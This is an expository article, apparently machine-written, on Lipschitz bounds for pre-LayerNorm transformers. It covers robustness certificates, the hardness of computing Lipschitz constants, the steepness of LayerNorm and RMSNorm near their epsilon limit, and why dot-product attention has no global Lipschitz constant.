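# Lipschitz bounds for pre-LayerNorm transformers and the difficulty of certifying large language models

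## Lipschitz constants, robustness certificates and the pre-LayerNorm transformer

A function is Lipschitz continuous if there is a fixed number L such that moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than L times that distance. The condition is named after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, who wrote an early form of it in 1864 while studying Fourier series, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on neural networks with a controlled L. Machine learning researchers became interested in it because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change a neural network's answer. If a network has a small known L, running it once on a given input is enough to prove that no alteration below a certain size can change its answer.

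Most large language models are transformers, networks that represent a text as a sequence of vectors and repeatedly mix and transform them. The common variety today, the pre-LayerNorm transformer, rescales the vectors before each of these steps. The same style of proof applies to it in principle, but the values of L that anyone can prove are enormous. The method's usefulness for language models depends on whether the models are really that sensitive or the proofs are very loose.

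### The constant, its bounds and the local constant

Let f turn input vectors into output vectors, and let D be the set of inputs under consideration, the domain. The Lipschitz constant of f on D is the smallest L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖ for all x and y in D.

The double bars denote the Euclidean norm, which is the ordinary length of a vector. Any number that satisfies the inequality is a Lipschitz bound, and the smallest such number is the Lipschitz constant. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction. For example, 3 and 10^50 are both valid bounds for a function with constant 2. For a neural network of any substantial size, one can normally compute only a bound.

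A function's Lipschitz constant depends on its domain. The map from x to x² has the constant 2R on the interval from −R to R, but no finite constant on the whole real line, because its slope grows without bound. Self-attention, the part of a transformer that mixes tokens, likewise has a finite Lipschitz constant on bounded inputs but not on the whole input space.

The local Lipschitz constant measures how steep a function is at one input. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024) define it in *How Smooth Is Attention?* as the operator norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output coordinate with respect to every input coordinate. The operator norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. When length is Euclidean, this factor is the matrix's largest singular value, also called the spectral norm. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz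 Constant of ReLU networks*, instead use "local" for the constant over a whole open set.

If f is differentiable and its domain is convex, meaning that it contains the straight segment between any two of its points, then the Lipschitz constant L equals the supremum of the local constants. L is no larger than this supremum because the change in f from x to y is the integral, along the segment between them, of the Jacobian applied to y − x. The length of that change is therefore at most the largest Jacobian norm on the segment times ‖y − x‖. L is no smaller than the supremum because a derivative is a limit of ratios of output change to input change, and none of those ratios exceeds L.

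This argument requires the set to be convex. Suppose a flat ring with inner radius 1 is cut along one radius, and f is the angle of a point measured from the cut. The slope of f is never above 1, but two points on either side of the cut can be arbitrarily close while their values of f differ by nearly 2π, so f has no Lipschitz constant. Castin and colleagues state the result for open, connected sets, a condition that is too weak because the cut ring satisfies it. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) includes the convexity condition. The error matters little in practice, because the usual restriction for attention, a limit on the length of every token vector, gives a convex set.

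Many networks are not differentiable everywhere, because they use functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and has no derivative at zero. A Lipschitz function is still differentiable almost everywhere, so the supremum can be taken over the points where the derivative exists. Jordan and Dimakis extend the result to the other points with a generalised Jacobian built from limits of nearby Jacobians. They also point out that automatic differentiation can return a wrong derivative. For example, the identity function can be written as 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and PyTorch then returns a slope of 2 at zero, where the true slope is 1. Almost all choices of weights avoid this problem.

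A Jacobian norm measured at one input is a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant, and a proved bound is an upper limit. Most of what researchers know about the constants of trained transformers consists of such limits, and the lower and upper limits can differ by many orders of magnitude.

### From a constant to a certificate

A classifier computes a score for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest score. In a language model, the possible answers are the tokens in its vocabulary, which are words and word fragments. The margin is the gap between the two highest scores.

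Suppose the score function F has the Lipschitz constant L, and let a be the winning answer at the input x and b any rival. Add a perturbation δ to the input. The vector of scores then moves by some Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ L‖δ‖, and the lead of a over b changes by Δ_a − Δ_b. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, two coordinates of a vector of length ‖Δ‖ differ by at most √2 ‖Δ‖. The worst case is the one in which the winner's score drops by ‖Δ‖/√2 and the rival's rises by the same amount. The lead after the perturbation is therefore at least the margin minus √2 L‖δ‖, and it stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is below

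radius = margin / (√2 L).

This radius is the certificate, which Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. Any upper bound on L can replace L, and the certificate remains valid, though a looser bound makes it smaller. The factor √2 comes from using the Euclidean norm on the scores. If one measures a change by its largest coordinate, the general formula in Brau and colleagues' tutorial has 2 instead.

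For a margin of 5, the radius is about 3.54 when L = 1, 0.354 when L = 10, and 0.0000035 when L = 10^6. Language models usually run in 16-bit arithmetic, where rounding alone moves a typical token vector by more than the smallest of these radii. Even 10^6 is a modest value of L in this field. Newhouse and colleagues trained a transformer with 145 million parameters, small for a language model, whose provable bound was 10^264.

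A slightly better version treats the last layer separately. Each answer's score is usually the product of a final internal vector and a row of weights, so a's lead over b depends on the weights only through the difference between their two rows. Tsuzuku and colleagues bound the Lipschitz constant of the network up to that vector by L_sub, then divide each lead by L_sub times the length of the row difference. The smallest result over all rivals is the certificate. It doesn't depend on the spectral norm of the whole output matrix, which may be determined by rows unrelated to the decision.

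The certificate proves that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct, as Brau and colleagues stress. A model that chooses the wrong capital city by a wide margin still gets a large certificate for that answer. Researchers therefore usually judge certified classifiers by the share of test inputs on which the prediction is both correct and certified at a chosen radius.

A certificate can be small because the prediction is fragile or because the bound is loose, and Tsuzuku and colleagues tried to separate the two causes on a small convolutional image classifier. After ordinary training, their bound was about 39.9 times the estimated Lipschitz constant over all inputs. That constant was only 1.13 times the one near the test image, and the radius implied by the nearby constant was 1.82 times smaller than the smallest successful attack they found. Nearly all of the gap between the certificate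 and the attack therefore came from the loose bound. (They estimated both constants from the largest gradients they could find, so the first ratio is if anything too high.) Training that rewarded large certificates cut the three ratios to 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15, and raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02. The experiment shows that the looseness of a bound can depend as much on how the network was trained as on the method of proof, though it doesn't show whether the gap would divide in the same proportions for a transformer.

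### Composition, and why the exact constant is out of reach

Almost every bound for a deep network starts from the composition rule. If g has the bound L₁ and f has the bound L₂, then f applied after g has the bound L₁L₂, because g stretches distances by a factor of at most L₁ and f stretches the result by a factor of at most L₂. The sum of the two functions has the bound L₁ + L₂. A residual connection adds a function's output to its input, which is the same as adding the identity map, whose constant is 1, so it turns a bound L into 1 + L.

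In a plain feed-forward network, which alternates matrix multiplications with ReLU, the rule bounds the Lipschitz constant by the product of the matrices' spectral norms. The true constant reaches that product only if, at every layer, the direction one matrix stretches most is mapped onto the direction the next stretches most, and trained matrices do not line up like this. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, measured how loose the bound is on networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer, which are small enough for a grid search over the input plane to come close to the true constant. They also tested SeqLip, a refinement that accounts for how neighbouring matrices line up.

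| Layers | Product of spectral norms | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

The product overestimates the Lipschitz constant by a factor of five at four layers and by a factor of more than a thousand at ten. The constant hardly grew between four and seven layers. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, the product was 3.62 × 10^7 and SeqLip gave about 5.45 × 10^6. Nobody can run a grid search on AlexNet to find out how far off these figures are.

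Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with two layers of weights. They showed that a fast algorithm for it could also maximise a convex quadratic function over a hypercube, a standard intractable problem. Exact computation is hard because the Jacobian depends on which neurons are on and which are off, and the number of possible patterns grows rapidly with the number of neurons.

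Approximation is also hard. Jordan and Dimakis showed, for two non-Euclidean norms and under a standard conjecture of complexity theory, that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer even within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. Their own exact method, which uses an integer-programming solver, takes exponential time in the worst case, and they did not expect it to scale to large image classifiers. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, have since answered most of the remaining questions. Exact computation is NP-hard in every p-norm, and approximation within any constant factor is NP-hard for networks with three or more layers. Listing all the linear pieces of the network takes time of order n^((ℓ−1)d), with n neurons per layer, ℓ layers and d inputs, and they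 proved under the same conjecture that essentially no faster method exists in general. In a language model, d is the number of tokens times the width of each token's vector.

These results concern worst-case networks, and a particular trained network may be easier. The theorems cover ReLU networks rather than transformers, but there is little reason to think attention and normalisation would make the problem easier.

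### The pre-LayerNorm block

A language model splits its input text into n tokens and looks up a vector of d numbers for each. These vectors are the rows of an n × d matrix X, the residual stream, to which every later block adds its output. Text cannot change by arbitrarily small amounts, so a Lipschitz bound for a language model limits how much the output can change relative to a change in these vectors. Applying the bound to changes in wording requires a further argument.

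Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) acts on one token's vector x at a time:

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the d entries of x, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The constant ε prevents division by zero, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it as about 10^−5. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed a cheaper variant, RMSNorm, that leaves out the mean and the shift β:

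RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / √(mean of the squared entries of x + ε)

In tests, RMSNorm performed comparably to LayerNorm with 7 to 64 per cent less running time, and the Llama, Mistral and Qwen model families now use it. Some accounts drop ε from the RMSNorm formula, but a Lipschitz analysis has to keep it, because only ε keeps the slope finite near an input whose entries are all zero. *LEMON* (2023), a paper on enlarging trained models, includes ε under the square root in its definitions of both LayerNorm and RMSNorm. The term pre-LayerNorm, or pre-LN, covers models with either kind of normalisation.

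Attention then mixes the tokens. Write U for the normalised table. Each attention head multiplies U by three learned matrices to get a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ for every token i, where queries and keys have length d_h. The steps are:

- score of token j for token i: sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d_h
- causal mask: discard every score with j > i, so that no token receives information from later ones
- weights: pᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(sᵢₖ) over all k ≤ i
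- output of the head for token i: the sum of pᵢⱼ vⱼ over all j ≤ i

The model concatenates the outputs of all heads and multiplies the result by one more matrix. Att(U) denotes the whole operation. The feed-forward part applies FFN(u) = φ(uW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂ to each token separately, where φ is ReLU in the classic design and often a smoother function in newer ones.

Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, set out the two ways of putting these parts together. A pre-LN block computes

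Y = X + Att(LN(X))
Z = Y + FFN(LN(Y))

with separate learned γ and β in each normalisation. After the last block comes one more normalisation and then the matrix that produces the scores. The original transformer had the post-LN order:

Y = LN(X + Att(X))
Z = LN(Y + FFN(Y))

The field switched from post-LN to pre-LN because pre-LN models are easier to train. Xiong and colleagues showed that in a post-LN model the gradients near the output are large at the start of training, so the learning rate has to start very low and rise gradually, a process called warm-up. On a German–English translation task, their post-LN model scored 8.45 BLEU without warm-up and about 34 with it, while pre-LN models did comparably well with no warm-up. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) calls pre-norm the current standard.

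The placement of LayerNorm affects Lipschitz bounds. In a pre-LN block, the stream enters each addition unchanged, so the Jacobian of each step is the identity plus the sublayer's Jacobian, and the composition rule gives a factor of one plus the sublayer's Lipschitz constant. The product of these factors is at least 1, and over dozens of blocks it is usually much larger. Nothing rescales the stream itself until the end, and *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) notes that its vectors can grow exponentially over the layers. The paper also describes Peri-LN, a recent variant that normalises each sublayer's output as well as its input. Emadi (2026) shows in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* that the Jacobian of a post-LN step has no unmodified identity term.

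Placing normalisation directly before attention limits the size of the vectors attention receives. By Emadi's estimate, the root-mean-square entry of a normalised vector is at most the largest absolute entry of γ plus the largest absolute entry of β, however large the stream has become. Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on such inputs, and without that the stack would have no finite bound.

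### Two ways to measure a change

A change to the input of a transformer is a table ΔX with one row per token, and researchers have measured its size in two main ways. The token-sum norm, or Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of all squared entries:

‖ΔX‖_F = √(sum over all tokens and coordinates of the squared change)

Castin and colleagues work with this one. Emadi uses the worst-token norm, the largest root-mean-square change in any single token:

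‖ΔX‖_∞ = largest value over the tokens i of ‖Δxᵢ‖ / √d

For n tokens of width d the two satisfy

‖ΔX‖_F / √(nd) ≤ ‖ΔX‖_∞ ≤ ‖ΔX‖_F / √d.

The left inequality is an equality when every token changes by the same amount, and the right one is an equality when only one token changes. A Lipschitz bound L in either norm therefore gives a bound of √n L in the other, where the √d cancels because input and output have the same width. For 1,024 tokens, the conversion multiplies the bound by 32.

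In the worst case, the two constants really do differ by this factor. For example, if every token in an attention head puts all its weight on the first token and copies it, then changing the first token changes all n outputs by the same amount. The change does not grow in the worst-token norm, so the constant is 1, but it grows by a factor of √n in the token-sum norm, so the constant is √n. The function's sensitivity therefore depends on the length of the text in the token-sum norm but not in the worst-token norm.

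The changes a certificate covers depend on whether its radius is measured by the worst token or by the token sum. Under a worst-token radius of 0.1, every token can change at once by a root-mean-square amount of 0.1. With 1,024 tokens of width 768, such a change can have a token-sum length of almost 89. A token-sum radius limits the combined change across all tokens, which an attacker may spread over the text or concentrate on one token.

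Other conventions add further factors. For a matrix that maps d_in coordinates to d_out, Newhouse and colleagues divide the spectral norm by √(d_out/d_in), so a matrix that widens its input fourfold has a rescaled norm of 1 when its spectral norm is 2. Published bounds that use different norms therefore cannot be ranked by size alone. Suppose that, for 1,024 tokens, one proof gives a bound of 1,000 in the token-sum norm and another gives 100 in the worst-token norm. Converting either bound to the other norm multiplies it by √1,024 = 32. In the token-sum norm, the second bound becomes 3,200, which is weaker than the first. In the worst-token norm, the first becomes 32,000, which is weaker than the second.

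## How steep layer normalisation can be

Layer normalisation handles each token separately, so its Lipschitz constant in both the token-sum and worst-token norms is the steepest slope it can have at a single token. The slope at a token is gentle when the token's coordinates are widely spread and extremely steep when they are almost equal.

### The Jacobians

Let **1** be the vector of ones, c = x − μ**1** the centred token, and s = √(σ² + ε) the number that LayerNorm divides by. Then LN(x) = γ ⊙ c/s + β. Suppose x changes by a very small vector v.

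The centred token changes by Pv, where P = I − **11**ᵀ/d is the matrix that subtracts the mean from a vector. Since s² = ‖c‖²/d + ε, the square s² changes by 2(c·v)/d, and s itself by (c·v)/(ds). By the quotient rule, c/s then changes by Pv/s − c(c·v)/(ds³). Collecting terms gives the Jacobian, which Emadi derives in the same form:

J_LN(x) = (1/s) diag(γ) (P − ccᵀ/(ds²))

Here diag(γ) is the diagonal matrix with the entries of γ. The matrix on the right sends **1** to zero, because adding the same number to every coordinate doesn't change the output. It multiplies c by ε/(σ² + ε), because stretching a token about its mean hardly changes the output. It leaves every direction perpendicular to both unchanged. Such a direction exists whenever a token has at least three coordinates, so when every entry of γ is 1, the Jacobian's norm is exactly 1/s, as *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026)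 also finds. When σ is far above √ε, this is approximately 1/σ. For general γ, the norm is at most max|γ|/s, where max|γ| is the largest absolute entry of γ.

RMSNorm skips the centring. With r = √(mean of the squared entries of x + ε), the same steps give

J_RMS(x) = (1/r) diag(γ) (I − xxᵀ/(dr²))

and for γ = 1 the norm is 1/r. The slope of RMSNorm therefore depends on how large the token is, and the slope of LayerNorm on how much its coordinates vary. The token [100, 100, 100], an example from Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, is as steep a point as LayerNorm has. RMSNorm has a slope of only 0.01 there.

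### The limit set by ε

Without ε, the slope has no upper limit. LayerNorm then gives [1, 2, 3] and [10, 20, 30] the same output, and in general LayerNorm(αx) = LayerNorm(x) for every α > 0. Differentiating both sides with respect to x gives J(αx) = J(x)/α, where J is the Jacobian, so shrinking a token tenfold makes the slope ten times steeper. Ye, Ma and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* that LayerNorm in this form is not Lipschitz continuous.

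Because ε keeps s at or above √ε, the slope is at most max|γ|/√ε. For γ = 1, this bound is about 316 when ε = 10^−5 and 1,000 when ε = 10^−6.

| Standard deviation σ of the token | Slope, ε = 10^−5 | Slope, ε = 10^−6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 316 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 302 | 707 |
| 0.01 | 95 | 99.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

LayerNorm attains the limit, or comes very close to it, at any token whose coordinates are all equal. There c = 0 and s = √ε, so the Jacobian is diag(γ)P/√ε. For γ = 1 its norm is exactly 1/√ε, because P has norm 1. If the entries of γ are unequal but two share the largest absolute value, raising one of those coordinates and lowering the other by the same amount attains the limit max|γ|/√ε. If a single entry is largest, the norm is at least √(1 − 1/d) times the limit, which is a shortfall of less than 0.1 per cent at width 768. RMSNorm attains its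 limit exactly, for every γ, at the token whose entries are all zero.

The Lipschitz constant of LayerNorm with γ = 1 and ε = 10^−5 is 316, so no better proof can lower the bound. But only very small changes are magnified that much. If a token has equal coordinates, adding t to half of them and subtracting t from the rest moves each output coordinate by t/√(t² + ε). Changes of 0.001, 0.01 and 1 therefore move each output coordinate by 0.30, 0.95 and 1.00. The magnification falls from 302 to 95 to 1 because no change of this kind can move an output coordinate by more than 1.

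### Looser published bounds

Several papers give larger numbers for the same layer.

| Source | Bound for γ = 1 | Value at d = 768, ε = 10^−5 |
|---|---|---|
| Emadi; *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* | 1/√ε | 316 |
| *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant* | √d/√ε | 8,760 |
| Ye and colleagues | d/√ε | 243,000 |

*Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant* (2023) has an extra √d in its bound because it adds ε to the sum of the squared entries, while the usual formula adds it to their mean. This makes the effective ε d times smaller. The bound is correct for that definition but too large for the standard one.

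Ye and colleagues use the standard definition but measure a change by its largest coordinate, and their very loose bound on the outer product ccᵀ gives a LayerNorm constant of d/√ε. Even in their norm, √d/√ε is enough. This follows from the Euclidean bound of 1/√ε, because a vector's Euclidean length is at least its largest coordinate and at most √d times that coordinate. Their bound for a whole layer multiplies two of these LayerNorm constants by spectral norms, which belong to the Euclidean norm. The constants remain valid there because d/√ε is larger than the Euclidean constant, but each is d times too large. At width 768, the two together inflate the bound for a single layer by a factor of about 590,000.

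*Terminal Velocity Matching* (2025), a paper on generative models, requires only that RMSNorm have a finite Lipschitz constant. It bounds the square of each Jacobian entry by 2/ε. Summing this bound over all d² entries and taking the square root would give a Lipschitz bound of √2·d/√ε, or about 343,000 at the same width.

### Capped size, magnified differences

Layer normalisation limits the size of the tokens entering attention but can greatly enlarge the differences between them, and a Lipschitz proof for attention depends on both quantities.

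Dividing by s limits the size of a normalised token. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the root-mean-square entry of the token is σ/√(σ² + ε), which is always below 1. A token of width 768 therefore enters attention with a length of at most 27.7, whether its length in the residual stream was 1 or 10,000. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* proves that when ε is zero, every normalised token lies on an ellipsoid with axes set by γ. A positive ε moves the token slightly inside the ellipsoid.

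The same division magnifies changes to tokens with little variance. Suppose one token has σ = 0.01 and another has σ = 100, and each changes in a direction that normalisation preserves. A root-mean-square change of 0.001 in the first and a change of 10 in the second both become about 0.1 after normalisation. A certificate's radius is measured before normalisation, so the first token can tolerate a change only one ten-thousandth as large as the second can. CenterNorm, which subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, avoids this magnification but loses the cap.

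For a single token, the slope of layer normalisation and the size of its output cannot both be at their maximum. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the mean square of the normalised token's entries plus ε times the squared slope equals 1. The slope therefore reaches its limit of 1/√ε only when the normalised token is zero, and it is far below that limit when the token is close to full size. A proof that takes the maximum of each separately is somewhat loose as a result. Taking them separately is still partly justified, because attention compares tokens with one another, and a token with almost no variance can appear in the same sequence as tokens of full size.

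Buehlmaier measured how the steepness carries over to a whole block, using a small looped transformer that applies one pre-LN block repeatedly to 16 tokens of width 32. After letting the loop settle, Buehlmaier rescaled the block's input by factors down to 0.003 and computed the local Lipschitz constant of the block's update, which is the largest singular value of its Jacobian, without the residual identity. As the smallest token's spread s shrank, this constant rose from 0.24 to 981. The product of s and the constant stayed between 2.2 and 4.2 while s changed by a factor of more than 1,000, so the 1/s rule still held approximately with the attention and feed-forward layers included.

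At a spread of about 0.004, perturbations grew by a factor of up to 147 over the next eight passes, but every perturbed run that Buehlmaier tried returned to its original resting state. This looped design adds the encoded input back before every pass. When only the loop's own state shrank, that input kept the spread near 0.8, and the local constant levelled off near 4. An ordinary language model has no such repeated input, though each block does add its output to the stream. The experiment also shows the need to monitor the smallest spread of any one token, which a norm over the whole text can hide.

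### Attention on the unit sphere

RMSNorm appears to avoid the problem. Without ε, it scales every token to length √d and then multiplies by γ. Attention then multiplies each token by the query, key and value matrices, which can absorb both γ and √d. RMSNorm followed by attention is therefore the same function as projection onto the unit sphere followed by attention with altered matrices. Castin and colleagues remark that a simple way to bound the combination is to apply their bound for attention to tokens of length at most 1.

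That bound covers only the second step, limiting how far the output moves when the projected tokens move. The projection has its own slope, 1/‖x‖, which grows without limit as x approaches zero. In a text of one token, attention gives that token a weight of 1, so the output is V′x/‖x‖, where V′ is the altered value matrix (including the output projection, if there is one). If u is a unit vector with ‖V′u‖ = 1, the inputs 0.001u and −0.001u are 0.002 apart and their outputs are 2 apart, a ratio of 1,000. Replacing 0.001 with smaller numbers makes the ratio arbitrarily large, so the projection followed by attention has no finite Lipschitz constant.

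The composition rule multiplies the two constants. With ε restored, the combined bound is max|γ|/√ε times the constant of attention on normalised tokens, and Emadi's bound for a pre-LN layer includes this factor. Moving to the unit sphere does not make the attention part smaller. It shortens the tokens by a factor of √d, but the query, key and value matrices each grow by the same factor, so a term that depends on the product of queries and keys is unchanged.

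A proof can give a tighter bound than 1/√ε if the tokens are known to stay away from the steep region. Suppose a token has standard deviation σ and an attacker may change it by a root-mean-square amount δ smaller than σ. Its standard deviation cannot fall below σ − δ, so the slope stays below max|γ|/√((σ − δ)² + ε). For σ = 1, δ = 0.1 and γ = 1, the factor is 1.11 instead of 316. This works well at the first normalisation, where the attacker's change is known. Deeper in the model, the proof must first bound how far the earlier blocks have moved the token. Once that bound exceeds σ, only the 1/√ε bound still applies, and its factor can recur across dozens of blocks.

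### Token sizes in trained models

Real tokens usually grow on their way through a pre-LN model, which takes them further from the steep region. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes growth of several orders of magnitude, in many models, between the input embeddings and the final layers. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured the increase in three models over the range of layers it analysed:

| Model | Growth in residual-stream length |
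|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4.3 times |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.5 times |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 4.4 times |

For a fixed γ, layer normalisation is 4.4 times less steep at a token that is 4.4 times larger. The stream grew by about 11 per cent per layer in GPT-2 small, 8 per cent in Gemma and 33 per cent in Qwen. *Intrinsic Structure* also fitted a linear model of how the stream changes from layer to layer, and its growth rate was within a few per cent of the measured one in each model. This is consistent with roughly exponential growth over the layers studied.

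In a pre-LN model, each block normalises its input before computing what it adds to the residual stream, so the size of that addition has a limit that depends only on the block's weights. If all blocks have similar limits, the stream can grow at most in proportion to the number of blocks. *LayerRoPE* reports the same rate from earlier work on residual connections. Faster growth, including exponential growth, requires later blocks to add larger outputs than earlier ones.

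Ratios do not show how far a token is from the worst case, because they leave out its starting size. The slope is probably steepest near the input. Common training code draws the initial token embeddings with a standard deviation of 0.02, which gives a slope of about 50, a sixth of the limit for ε = 10^−5, though training then changes the embeddings. To come within a factor of √2 of the limit, a token would need a standard deviation below 0.003. Once a token grows to a standard deviation of 1, its slope is 316 times below the limit. The published averages are also a poor guide to the smallest token in a text, which determines the steepest slope.

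The steepness also depends on the learned scale γ. Across 16 language models, *LayerRoPE* found that the magnitude of γ changes systematically with depth and that about 99 per cent of its dimensions follow a shared path through the layers. The figures for γ = 1 therefore need rescaling at each layer of a real model.

Growth of the residual stream also changes what later blocks can do. In a pre-norm model, the next block responds to the direction of a token's vector far more than to its length, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that an update that would turn a short vector considerably hardly turns a long one. An outside perturbation of fixed size becomes less effective for the same reason, but growth gives no such protection if the earlier blocks have enlarged the perturbation along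 with the stream.

### Query-key normalisation

Some recent models, including the Qwen3 family, also apply RMSNorm to each head's query and key vectors before taking dot products. This query-key normalisation limits the attention scores regardless of the query and key matrices. With γ = 1 and a head width d_h of 64, each normalised query and key has a length of at most 8. Their dot product therefore lies between −64 and 64, and dividing by √d_h gives a score between −8 and 8.

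Without query-key normalisation, the corresponding limit in a model of width 768 is 96 times the product of the spectral norms of the query and key matrices, so it grows with the weights. Query-key normalisation also removes the effect of weight size on the slope at ordinary tokens. If the query matrix becomes ten times larger, so does the query vector, and the slope of the second normalisation becomes ten times smaller.

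However, the step adds another factor of up to 1/√ε to a worst-case bound on the path from the residual stream to the scores. Unlike many products of worst cases, this one can occur, for example at a token of zeros in a model that uses RMSNorm throughout and has no bias terms. The first normalisation is steepest at zero and returns zeros, so the query is also zero and the second normalisation is at its steepest too. With γ = 1, the slope from the token to its normalised query is exactly the spectral norm of the query matrix divided by ε. That is 100,000 times the norm for ε = 10^−5 and a million times for ε = 10^−6, even though the scores always stay between −8 and 8.

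## Bounds proved for a single attention layer

Attention multiplies token vectors by one another, so how sharply its output can change depends on their norms. The bounds for attention therefore rely on the limit that layer normalisation puts on those norms.

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the normalised tokens that enter one attention head. The query matrix Q and the key matrix K combine into A = KᵀQ/√d_h, so the score of token j for token i is (Axᵢ) · xⱼ. Softmax turns these scores into weights pᵢⱼ. The head's output for token i is Vmᵢ, where V is the value matrix and mᵢ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼxⱼ is the weighted average of the tokens. For now there is no causal mask, so each sum runs over all n tokens.

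Suppose every token xⱼ moves by a very small vector εⱼ. By the product rule, the average mᵢ changes by the sum of three parts:

- copying: Σⱼ pᵢⱼ εⱼ, because the average moves along with the tokens in it
- keys: Σⱼ pᵢⱼ (xⱼ − mᵢ)(Axᵢ · εⱼ), because moving token j changes its score for token i
- query: CᵢAεᵢ, because moving token i changes all the scores it gives out

Here Cᵢ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ (xⱼ − mᵢ)(xⱼ − mᵢ)ᵀ is the covariance matrix of the tokens under the attention weights. When the tokens are single numbers, it is their weighted variance.

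### Why there is no global constant

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product attention is not Lipschitz continuous, and the variance in the query part is the reason. Take three tokens that are single numbers, 0, R and −R, and set A = V = 1. The first token is zero, so all its scores are zero and it gives each token a weight of 1/3. Now move only the first token. The copying part contributes 1/3 to the slope of its output. The key part contributes nothing, because it contains the factor x₁ = 0. The query part contributes the variance, which is (0 + R² + R²)/3. The slope is therefore

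1/3 + 2R²/3,

which is 1 for R = 1, 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. Since R can be as large as one likes, no single number bounds the slope.

Only small movements are magnified this much. For R = 100, moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 moves its output from 0 to 57.5, but moving it to 0.1 only brings the output to 99.995. The output is an average of the tokens, so it can't exceed 100, and when the first token is at 0.1, nearly all the weight is already on the token at R.

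*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the map from scores to weights has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/2 in every p-norm, so softmax does not cause the unbounded slope. Luo and colleagues point out that some earlier work used 1. Real attention scores come very close to the 1/2 limit, with the largest ratios measured on one set of test questions being 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3. The factor R² comes from the tokens. Moving the first token by t changes a score by as much as Rt, and shifting weight from a token at −R to one at R moves the output by 2R times the weight shifted.

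Kim and colleagues extend the argument to vectors and to every p-norm. Adding a bias to the queries doesn't make the layer Lipschitz if the query matrix has full rank, because some other token then produces a query of zero. A causal mask doesn't either, because a zero token in the last position still attends to all the others.

They warn that training may become unstable when some inputs to attention are close to zero and others are large. Layer normalisation can produce this mixture, because with β = 0 it maps a token with equal coordinates to the zero vector. Both LayerNorm and the query part of attention can be steepest at such a token, so the composition rule's bound, the product of their maximum slopes, can be close to the true Lipschitz constant.

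If no token is longer than R, dot-product attention has a finite Lipschitz constant, because it is continuously differentiable and its slope therefore has a maximum on that bounded set. *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) proves the same for cross-attention, where the queries come from one text and the keys and values from another. All existing upper bounds for ordinary dot-product attention assume bounded tokens, according to *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025). Kim and colleagues instead changed the scoring rule, and their L2 attention has a finite constant without that assumption.

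### An upper bound that grows like √n

Castin and colleagues proved that if every token has length at most R, the Lipschitz constant of one unmasked head in the token-sum norm is at most

√3 ‖V‖ (‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n)^½.

The norms of V and A are spectral norms. R bounds the norm of each token separately, so the matrix of all n tokens can have a Frobenius norm as large as √n R.

The factors come from the three parts of the change. Suppose the movements εⱼ have a combined length of 1.

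- Copying moves each output by at most 1 before V acts. There are n outputs, so their combined movement is at most √n. This is the lone n in the formula.
- The key part moves each output by at most ‖A‖R². One factor R comes from the length of the query token, and the other from the spread of the tokens around their average. Moving one token can affect all n outputs, so the combined movement is at most √n ‖A‖R².
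- The query part moves output i by at most ‖A‖R²‖εᵢ‖, since a variance of tokens no longer than R is at most R². Each token has only one query, so the combined movement is at most ‖A‖R², however long the text is. This is the 1 in 4n + 1.

The value matrix then stretches any vector by a factor of at most ‖V‖. The proof combines the three parts using the inequality (a + b + c)² ≤ 3(a² + b² + c²), which gives the factor of √3.

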